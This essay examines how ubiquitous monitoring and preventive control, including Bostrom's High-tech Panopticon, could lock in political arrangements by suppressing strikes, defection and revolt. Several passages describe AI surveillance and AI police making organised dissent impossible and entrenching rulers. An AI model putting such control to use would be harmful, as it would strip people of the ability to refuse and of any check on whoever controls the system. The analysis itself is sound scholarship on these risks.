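# Lock-in through ubiquitous monitoring and control: how a system that removes shocks can end people's ability to refuse

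## What does it mean to lock in an arrangement through monitoring and control?

Lock-in through monitoring and control is the possibility that a system built to stop harmful acts before they happen would also make a political or social arrangement permanent. The arrangement might be a ruler, a constitution, a body of law or a set of values. In the past, people have changed such arrangements by breaking laws, going on strike, deserting, leaking documents and refusing to fire on crowds, often when a war or an economic collapse had left the government weak. Whoever runs the system would see nearly all of these as disturbances, so a system that detects and stops every disturbance would also stop people from refusing in these ways.

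People could build such a system without wanting to end anyone's ability to refuse. They may only want to stop terrorists from releasing an engineered virus. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had this sort of danger in mind when he described a "High-tech Panopticon", a hypothetical scheme in which everyone wears a monitoring device. Whether people lose the ability to refuse depends on what the system watches for, who controls it and what it still lets people do. It also depends on what "lock-in" means, which writers on the subject disagree about.

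### Three accounts of lock-in

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats lock-in as the common element in existential catastrophes. Humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures": extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia that civilisation cannot leave. Key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions by the group Formation Research, reports that Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its preferred world on everyone else. In an undesired one, people do not want the world they have, but the structure of society keeps them from coordinating to change it. In a desired one, people mistakenly want the world they have. Monitoring and control most obviously fits the enforced kind. It could also produce the undesired kind if the system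 kept breaking up every attempt to coordinate after the rulers had stopped believing in the arrangement.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) rejects Ord's definition because it refers to an ability to change something without specifying whose ability. This problem is worst for agents designed to dislike certain changes. For example, it is unclear whether a guard who can never want to open a gate is able to open it. The paper instead defines lock-in using probability. An important feature of society's long-run future becomes locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and a much smaller set of possibilities has non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still having to treat the weather as random.

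William MacAskill, another philosopher, calls this the best definition available but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers the phrase in the title, which covers effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good one should expect the future to be. "Lock-in" wrongly suggests a sharp boundary, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. It also suggests that everything stands still. But if either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its system of government might keep changing for a long time, and which country had won would still have settled a great deal.

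The Formation Research survey instead defines lock-in as constancy, meaning that a feature stays the same, within some margin of error, from one date until a much later one. The Great Wall of China counts under this definition. Constancy is easier to measure than an ideal observer's probabilities, but it excludes both MacAskill's example of the dominant power and a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later post by a founder of the same group, says "persistent path dependence" may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because the shorter term gets the point across.

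### Rulers who could change course and never will

One case shows the disagreement. Suppose a council of nine governs a country, and a very reliable security system stops every attempt to remove it. Five members could vote to hold free elections at any time, but they never will, and they choose successors who never will either.

Under Ord's wording, whether the arrangement is locked in depends on whose abilities count, since change is almost impossible for the citizens but takes only one vote of the council. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, the council's unused ability does not matter. The arrangement is locked in because a well-informed observer would put the chance of elections near zero. MacAskill agrees in substance and regards such cases as central. They are a main reason for the change of vocabulary, because "lock-in" suggests a locked room, and the rulers could leave this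 state at will.

The probability account handles the council better, but it has a drawback that Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so. Both have a narrow range of likely futures. However, nobody under the council can refuse the arrangement, even if everyone wants to, whereas anyone in the reflective society can, though hardly anyone wants to.

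Lock-in and the loss of refusal can each occur without the other. An erratic dictator with perfect security could leave the population no way to refuse while the country's long-run future remained undecided, since the dictator might reverse any policy or give up power. We should therefore judge lock-in by how likely an arrangement is to last, and refusal by Ord's concern, what people are able to change, as long as we specify which people.

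### Monitoring, prediction and intervention

Monitoring means collecting information about what people do, say and own, and where they go. Prediction uses that information to estimate what they will do next. Intervention means acting on the estimate, such as by keeping a door shut, freezing a bank account or sending officers. Unlike punishment, preemptive intervention stops an act before it happens.

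Each of these functions is fairly weak alone. Monitoring by itself produces records, which may help convict a saboteur after the bridge has come down. Prediction with little monitoring yields generalities, such as that riots tend to follow a jump in the price of bread. Intervention without information is crude. A government that cannot tell who plans to march has to close the whole square, which annoys thousands of people who had no plans to march. Even two of these functions together are limited. A secret police with full files and good analysts may learn of a general strike a week ahead and still need many officers willing to break it.

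With all three in place, monitoring supplies data for predictions, predictions narrow intervention to a few people, and the result of each intervention improves the next prediction. Finnveden and colleagues expect this kind of learning, in which a system that notices a mistake can adapt so that it repeats the mistake less often. They also doubt that stability would require watching everything. They think a dominant institution would have to control access to military capabilities, the ability to escape its reach and, possibly, the spread of some ideas. MacAskill points out that better forecasts would also make leaders less likely to lose power through their own blunders.

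### Four kinds of refusal

Refusal means declining to comply or take part, alone or together with others. It takes four main forms:

- An individual disobeys, for example by attending a banned religious service.
- An official declines an order. A clerk mislays the deportation list, or a soldier aims high.
- A group withholds cooperation, as in a strike, a boycott or a mass refusal to pay rent.
- A person leaves the job, the party or the country.

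The standard explanation of why refusal can bring down a government comes from Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent struggle. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources: authority (people's belief that they ought to obey), the number of people who help, those people's skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions. All six depend on cooperation. Even sanctions require police and soldiers, who can become lax or mutiny, and punishment works only if people fear it and go back to obeying. Sharp adds that the more extensive and detailed the rulers' control is, the more assistance they need. For most of history this limited monitoring, because a state that wanted to watch everyone had to recruit many watchers, any of whom might refuse.

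A fourteenth-century Chinese parable that Sharp retells in *From Dictatorship to Democracy* illustrates the theory. An old man lives off a troop of monkeys, who gather fruit and give him a tenth of it under threat of flogging. One day a small monkey asks whether the old man planted the trees. He did not, and the other monkeys immediately realize that they don't need him. That night, while he sleeps, they tear down the stockade, take his stores and leave for good, and he starves. Sharp tells the story for its lesson about dependence, but for monitoring it also matters that the monkeys could talk among themselves and that the old man slept. A master who overheard the conversation, or who never slept, would have kept his monkeys. A master with machines to pick the fruit would not have starved without the monkeys, and *AGI and Lock-in* envisages this situation once AI can do every task as well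 and as cheaply as a person.

Sharp argues that refusal must be collective to threaten a government. Rulers can deal one by one with subjects who have no independent organisation, so people need bodies through which they can act together, such as unions, churches, villages, political parties and even gardening clubs. Monitoring threatens these bodies more than it threatens the lone dissenter, whom rulers could usually handle without it. In the takeover scenario in *Here Are The Pathways*, the usurper relies on AI surveillance to make organised dissent nearly impossible.

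Martin (1989), in a sympathetic review titled *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, identifies a serious weakness in Sharp's picture, which is that societies do not divide neatly into rulers and subjects. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Many people gain something from the system that oppresses them, and differences of wages, status, gender and ethnicity divide the workers who would have to walk out together. Under these conditions, people cannot simply withdraw consent. Martin also argues that their ability to do so depends partly on technology. A community that feeds and houses itself can hold out longer than one that depends on distant suppliers, and telephones serve resisters better than television because they let people talk to one another. Martin wrote before mass digital surveillance, but his argument applies directly to it, since a telephone network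 that lets the government monitor every conversation is much less useful to resisters. If anything, his objection strengthens the case against ubiquitous monitoring, because refusal is easier to prevent when it is already hard to organise.

Leaving works differently from the other forms of refusal. The economist Albert Hirschman separated two responses to an unsatisfactory relationship, exit and voice. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from the relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. A strike combines the two, because the workers withdraw their labour but keep their claim to the job and say what would bring them back. Emigration is closer to pure exit. It protects the person who leaves and puts pressure on a government that needs its people, but it requires somewhere else to go. A control system that covered the whole world would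 leave nowhere to go, and Finnveden and colleagues think preventing escape is one of the things a dominant institution may need to do.

### Refusal and contestation

Contestation means challenging a decision through a channel that can change it, such as a court, an election, the press or a protest. It is close to what Hirschman called "voice". A conscript who appeals to a tribunal is contesting the draft, while one who stays at home is refusing it. Some people do both, and a march that blocks a road is hard to classify as either.

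A society needs contestation as well as refusal, because refusal can stop a policy without replacing it. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd have not decided who should govern next. People with bad causes can also refuse, as American officials did when they would not desegregate schools. Without courts and elections, the only way to settle which refusals should prevail is a test of strength.

The need for refusal is easier to overlook. If a court strikes down an emergency decree and the government ignores the ruling, the ruling takes effect only if enough clerks and police officers refuse to apply the decree. Similarly, if an incumbent loses an election and tries to stay in power, the result takes effect only if enough officials refuse to keep obeying. Usually nobody has to refuse, because the incumbent expects that they would and so complies.

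A monitoring system might block revolts and still let people vote. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that preventing revolutions need not leave the population powerless, since an institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This design is coherent and probably the most attractive one available, but it needs some way to make the people who control the system give way when they lose a vote. On Sharp's theory, they have had to give way because they needed the help of others, and a system that no longer needs that help has to supply another reason. MacAskill describes one candidate, in which the AI systems that do the policing and soldiering obey a constitution and prevent anyone from violating it. This would protect the election result, but it would also protect any mistakes in the constitution, because nobody could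 refuse to carry them out.

### Shocks that harm people and shocks that weaken rulers

A shock is a sudden event, such as a recession, a military defeat, an epidemic or a leader's death, that briefly weakens those in power or changes what people expect of one another. A flood in a remote province can hurt the population but hardly affect the government, while an elderly dictator's natural death can weaken the government but hurt almost nobody. If every event did only one or the other, a system's designer could aim to prevent those that hurt people and allow those that weaken the government.

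Many shocks both harm people and threaten rulers' hold on power. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and Germany's defeat ended Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich after twelve years. Disease, floods and droughts have often upended the existing order, as MacAskill notes, and advanced technology should make almost all such risks predictable and manageable. That would save a great many lives, but it would also prevent the crises in which rulers have been easiest to remove.

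It is uncertain how much any one kind of shock matters, even a leader's death, which looks like the simplest case. Finnveden and colleagues report two views that are hard to reconcile. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg's figure is right, ending deaths from ageing would change little on its own, because other things would still remove dictators. A comprehensive system would be designed to prevent those as well.

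A government that can prevent a famine should do so, even though famines have helped to cause revolutions. But people who have in practice relied on such crises for a chance to refuse would then need another way to refuse, and a system that also prevents disobedience removes the obvious alternatives.

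## Why would anyone build a system that stops harm before it happens?

The law deals with most crimes after they happen. Society can tolerate this because it survives burglaries and even murders, and because the threat of prison deters many people. But no punishment could make up for an act that killed a hundred million people, and someone willing to die in the attempt would not fear prison. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for being able to stop such acts in advance.

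Nick Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can return a ball to the urn after drawing it.

With nuclear weapons, the luck was that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, and that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered this in 1933. Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep the discovery secret without telling them what it is. If the American government bans physics research, the physicists who lose their jobs guess why, and scientists abroad make the same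 discovery. If it confiscates glass and batteries, people hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and curious people then destroy many cities, and governments turn to informants, police raids and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

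- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make crime by individuals and small groups virtually impossible, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

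### People whom punishment cannot deter

The more harm a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. If they make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if they make a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, one successful team is enough, and civilisation would probably last only a few years.

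Threats of punishment do not solve this problem, because some people would go ahead even if they were certain to get caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which in 2019 meant more than 7,700 people. He offers no data for the rate, though he notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Even if the police stopped 99.9 per cent of 7,700 people trying to release a pathogen, about eight would succeed.

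Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. It might take one, hundreds or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, that is between a tenth and a twentieth of the range.

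Other remedies also have gaps. Ending technological progress would require stopping invention everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Avoiding particularly dangerous research can buy time, but secrecy fails when somebody else rediscovers the secret. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. He concludes that a general defence against weapons of this kind needs preventive policing, an extremely reliable ability to intercept anyone preparing a highly illegal act.

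Stopping harm before it happens also requires global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that harbours pirates. Domestic policing also cannot remove dangers that come from states themselves, such as a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom thinks that combining worldwide policing with global governance would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

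### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes the High-tech Panopticon to show how intensive this policing could become. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in many directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the AI detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Arrest or some other penalty follows only if the wearer ignores repeated warnings.

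People may take off the tag only where other sensors can do its job, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the full range of ways someone could use the system.

He writes that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He assumes the $140 rather than estimating it from equipment prices. For 7.7 billion people, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. In 2019 world output per person was roughly $17,000 after adjusting for price differences between countries, which makes the share about 0.8 per cent. At market exchange rates it was roughly $11,000, which makes the share about 1.2 per cent, so the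 claim held only on the adjusted measure. Governments could find the money either way, since they already spent more than $1.1 trillion a year on their armed forces.

Staffing may be a tighter constraint. If the AI relayed one minute of each person's day, watching it would take about 16 million officers working eight-hour shifts with no days off, and paying each $67,000 a year would use up the whole budget. The system is affordable only if machines make nearly all the judgements. Sharp pointed out that rulers who want detailed control need many helpers, any of whom might refuse, and a system run this way escapes that limit.

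### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom sees two ways a society might arrive at the Panopticon, neither of which requires anyone to want a tyranny. It might drift there as monitoring gets cheaper and people accept it because it is convenient or prevents outrages such as child abuse, until full surveillance is only a small step away. Or a disaster might frighten governments into building it quickly. He expects that after attackers had ruined a few major cities, the public would strongly support even a policy that locked up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

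But waiting for the disaster could mean acting too late. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to commit mass murder, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate the system.

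Rapid progress in AI would leave even less time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones might then arrive within a few years of each other, and institutions that learn by slow trial and error would struggle to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years.

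Under these conditions a government has a real safety reason to install equipment that would also keep it in power. AI that can search vast amounts of surveillance data for a bioterrorist can search the same data for dissenters. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge both uses and count catching coup plotters among the possible benefits. That is a benefit if the plotters want to overthrow a democracy, but if they are officers planning to remove a dictator, catching them may close off one of the few ways to end the dictatorship.

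The same pressures favour world government. One country or coalition might outgrow all the others, or the major powers might agree to manage dangerous technology together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a world constitution could last for an extremely long time with no rival states and with AI to enforce it.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", although the newspaper's report of a talk in April 2019, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, presented him as arguing for it. In his on-stage conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, he acknowledged "massive risks" in both surveillance and global governance.

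Bostrom treats the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims to have found one considerable reason for more surveillance and global governance, and he says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against such measures, which he discusses only briefly because he thinks readers already know them.

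The argument also supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. It gives no reason to suppress heresy or unlicensed street trading. This limit would be an important safeguard if a government kept to it. But Bostrom suggests that at $140 a person the Panopticon would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. A government gets those savings only by using the system on ordinary crimes, so a government that built it partly to save money would exceed the limit from the start. The argument also does not require the system to be legitimate. The hypothesis is consistent with a single dominant superpower imposing it on everyone else.

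Bostrom himself describes how such a system could lead to lock-in. It could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In an endnote, he considers rulers willing to kill much of their own population. Today this would usually hurt the rulers by causing revolts and wrecking the economy, but AI police and robot workers could prevent both. He adds that rulers with such police would also have less need to kill anyone to stay in power.

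### Objections to the argument

One objection to preventive monitoring is that very few people want to kill millions, and those who do may lack the skill, patience or accomplices. This is a good objection when a weapon requires a competent team and does limited damage, as Bostrom accepts in his example of the small bomb. It is much weaker when a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining disagreement is about whether any weapon will ever be that destructive and also easy to make.

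In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such technologies are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Nobody can settle the question by experiment because, as he points out, it concerns all possible future technologies and whatever defences exist alongside them. He also argues against relying on experience, since one discovery could end a long safe record. As an example, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where ordinary fires do not burn, and deserts of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would know almost nothing of fire until they understood a good deal of chemistry. After that, anyone who could make a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the deserts alight, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.

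Defensive technology might make surveillance unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and better tracking of new pathogens, none of which requires anyone to wear a camera. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, but doubts that they would be enough where attack remains easier than defence. His doubt is partly true by definition, because a "black ball" is a technology that devastates civilisation by default, and a pathogen that masks can stop does not do that. But a government may have to choose between masks and cameras before it knows which kind of pathogen it faces.

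In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats invention as too random. Researchers could map which technologies depend on which others, and society could then avoid inventing the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls black balls. Such a map would be valuable if it worked, but attackers could use it too. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information, and Nielsen suggests that for some weapons, knowing what to look for may be almost enough to produce them.

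Ćirković also worries that surveillance would create more attackers. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people like her, more surveillance would produce more attackers, which would seem to justify more surveillance. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. But even a fairly small effect could matter when one successful attack is enough. If police stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, doubling the 7,700 attackers would raise the number who succeed from about eight to about fifteen.

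The objection most relevant to lock-in is that the system is itself a catastrophic risk, because whoever controlled it could misuse it and nobody could remove them. Bostrom replies that designers could require the consent of several independent parties before the system operates. Nielsen is "extremely hesitant" about the Panopticon but also hopes someone could design surveillance that protects liberty as well as today's institutions do. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a reckless one begun in a panic. That is possible, but later governments would inherit the system whatever its builders intended.

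Bostrom's last reply is that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Suppose a society puts the chance of a black ball this century at 10 per cent and expects the system to stop four out of five. The system then cuts the risk of devastation by 8 percentage points. If devastation and permanent tyranny are equally bad, the system is worth having only if it adds less than 8 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and the two outcomes may not be equally bad. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, and a civilisation that lost 15 per cent of its people might recover. A locked-in tyranny is, by definition, very unlikely to end. People who care mainly about the long-run future should therefore want stronger evidence for building the system than they would if the two outcomes were equally bad,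 unless the black ball they fear would kill everyone.

### Fear of catastrophe as a route to tyranny

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, thinks people should worry more about the government they would accept to feel safe. The New World quotes him as saying that the default political solution to every existential risk is "one-world governance", and that a totalitarian world state should count as one of those risks. He expresses this idea through the figure of the Antichrist, the deceiver of Christian prophecy.

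In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution, Thiel says older novels about the Antichrist don't adequately explain how one man takes over the world. He thinks fear of catastrophe since 1945 explains it. The interviewer compares a frightening film from 1946, which offered a choice between one world and destruction, with a line from Bostrom's paper about the need for effective global governance, and Thiel replies that "it is the same". As Arc quotes him, this fear makes a takeover possible because people terrified of a third world war want peace at any price and don't "think too hard about the details of the peace".

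Thiel's claim about fear does not depend on the theology, and Bostrom largely agrees with it, since he expects people to support mass imprisonment after cities are destroyed. But Thiel's warning offers no way to tell an exaggerated danger from a real one. If a battery and some glass could destroy a city, people who dismissed the danger as exaggerated would die. The warning also leaves out the gradual route, in which people accept monitoring because it is convenient, without being frightened into it.

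Thiel is less accurate about what Bostrom wants. In a lecture reported by Reason (2025), Thiel lists Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. Bostrom rejects a general halt to science, and he sees policing and global governance as having the benefit, among others, of letting research continue safely.

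Critics have also questioned Thiel's motives. His later essay for the magazine *First Things* describes an Antichrist who talks about safety, ethics and global coordination and builds harmonised systems of regulation. Fortune (2026) remarks that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Brown Political Review notes that he is a founder and the chairman of Palantir, a company the American government selected to compile data on its citizens. Neither criticism shows that he is wrong about fear, but Palantir's work shows that a national government can buy surveillance from a contractor without a world government demanding it.

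## How do shocks give people a chance to refuse?

A worker who would probably lose the job by striking alone will probably keep it if ten thousand others strike too. Because the risk of refusing depends on how many other people refuse, a small change in circumstances can make most people switch from obeying to refusing. Wars, recessions and epidemics can cause such a change.

### Two crowds in a square

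In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) presents a simple model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Joining a riot becomes less risky as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one member. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 others have joined.

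Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

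A shock can restore the cascade. Suppose news of a military defeat makes punishment seem less likely, so that everyone in the second crowd needs one fewer companion. The two people who were waiting for two others now wait for only one. The instigator acts, those two join, and the remaining 97 follow, without anyone having to change their opinion of the government.

But if the police detain the instigator that morning, nobody acts even after the defeat, because everyone left in the square is waiting for someone else to act. A monitoring system can therefore block refusal by preventing the shock or by stopping the person who would act first, without the police having to deal with the other 99 people.

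Keeping shocks small also leaves the police fewer first movers to find. If a bigger shock lowered every threshold by ten, 11 people in the second crowd would act without waiting for anyone. The police would have to stop all 11, because if they missed one, everybody still in the square would join. A government that reliably finds first movers can, in turn, survive larger shocks.

The general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12.2, the process stops after five or six people have acted, but if it is 12.3, practically everyone ends up acting. Macy and Evtushenko point out in *Threshold Models Revised* that the model shifted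 attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest varies among them.

The model is deliberately simple. It takes people's thresholds as given and assumes that nobody leaves after joining. Real shocks also affect people unevenly. A recession, for example, leaves an unemployed worker with less to lose but may make an employed one more anxious to keep a job. Monitoring can raise thresholds too, because a crowd offers less safety if cameras can identify everyone in it.

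### Why revolutions are surprising

The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised the governments that fell, the people who overthrew them and scholars of the region. The economist Timur Kuran attributes the surprise to preference falsification, or publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold. East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule, which made governments that most of them despised look invincible, even to themselves. Once enough people lost their fear of showing what they thought, opposition could grow explosively.

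Even an honest poll of everyone's private opinion of the government might show no difference between Granovetter's two crowds. To predict what the crowds would do, an observer would need to know each person's threshold, and many people do not know their own because they have never had to decide. A shock would then change the thresholds, so even a perfect list of them would be out of date.

Monitoring could either increase or reduce what a government knows about its people. People who fear surveillance have more reason to hide their opinions, so a government that listens to public conversation may mostly hear people repeat its own slogans. But a government that could read private messages and observe what people do when they feel safe might learn more about their thresholds, meaning how many others would have to refuse before they did, than they know about each other's. For example, it might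 discover that a clerk would walk out if two colleagues did, and transfer one of the colleagues. Without this information, a cautious government has to treat every instigator as someone who might start a revolution, because it can't tell whether enough people would follow.

The historian Stephen Kotkin's *Uncivil Society* disputes how much the crowds mattered in 1989. It argues that, except in Poland, the communist establishment brought down its own system, a view that a reviewer in The New York Review of Books finds stridently revisionist. The book compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. A bank run is also a cascade, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so. If Kotkin is right, the thresholds that mattered most belonged to party officials, and a government trying to prevent another 1989 would need to watch its own staff at least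 as closely as the public.

Protests can also be a late symptom of a government's collapse. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) cites the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who observed that mass protest in Latin America usually came after democratisation was well under way and opposition had become less risky. People with high thresholds would behave this way. The largest protests may therefore be poor evidence of what started the change.

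### Why elites give away power

A government that survives a cascade of protest can go back to its old habits once the crowd has gone home. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that Western elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century because of the threat of revolution. In their account, nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying the poor after the danger had passed, so elites gave up some of their power by letting poorer people vote to tax them.

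In the model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it destroys some of the economy's capital, and only a share μ survives. In a high-threat period, μ equals μʰ, and the poor would gain by revolting. In a low-threat period, μ equals μˡ, which is zero, so the poor do not revolt because there would be nothing left to seize. Each period is high-threat with probability q, regardless of the period before.

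The elite has two ways to prevent a revolution in a high-threat period. It can keep power and transfer money to the poor, or it can extend the franchise, after which the poor majority sets the tax rate. Taxes have an upper limit in either case, because if they rose too high people would move their capital into home production, which the state cannot tax. In a low-threat period the elite has no reason to do anything for the poor, so it doesn't extend the franchise and sets the tax rate to zero. The poor know this, so they value a promise of future transfers only if they expect to pose a threat again soon.

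Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, the largest possible transfer adds 5, and people value a payment next year at 90 per cent of the same payment now. The present value of all the person's income is then:

- 100 if the elite never pays anything;
- 105 if it pays once, during the present crisis;
- 105 + 45q if it keeps power and pays the maximum in this crisis and every later one;
- 150 under democracy, when the transfer comes every year.

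Suppose also that a revolution is worth 130. The elite's best offer short of democracy matches this when 105 + 45q = 130, so the critical value q* is about 0.56. If q is 0.8, the best offer is worth 141, and the elite can keep power by buying off the poor with repeated transfers. If q is 0.1, the best offer is worth only 109.5, and the elite must extend the vote to avoid a revolution. More generally, if income is a, the largest transfer is T and the discount factor is β, the best offer is worth a/(1 − β) + T + βqT/(1 − β). Greater inequality raises q* because the poor have more to gain by seizing the elite's wealth.

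Oddly, this implies that people who can threaten the elite nearly all the time are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, gave more people the vote.

The cutoff at q* is less sharp than it looks. If q is 0.2, the poor would reject a promise of transfers alone, which is worth 114. But if they expected to get the vote in the next crisis, accepting one more payment now would be worth about 137, so they would wait and the elite would do better to postpone reform. Yet if the elite always postponed reform, the poor would have no reason to expect the vote and would revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson amended their original proposition in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*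 (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the amendment. In this example, the difficulty affects only values of q between about 0.11 and 0.56. Below that range the elite has to share power at the first crisis, and above it transfers are enough.

If q is zero, the crisis never comes, and the elite pays no transfers and never gives the poor the vote. If q is very small, the crisis still comes eventually. The poor wait ten years on average for a crisis that gets them the vote when q is 0.1, and a century when q is 0.01. A government that reduced q from 0.8 to 0.1 might bring democracy closer by making its promises of money less credible, while one that reduced it to zero would never have to concede anything.

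A monitoring system could also make revolution less attractive without preventing crises. If the police could catch the organisers, so that a revolution was worth less than 100 to the poor even in a crisis, the poor would get neither votes nor money. The model gives the elite no way to repress the poor. But democracy costs the elite 5 a year for each poor person, so the elite would be better off with any reliable system of control that cost less.

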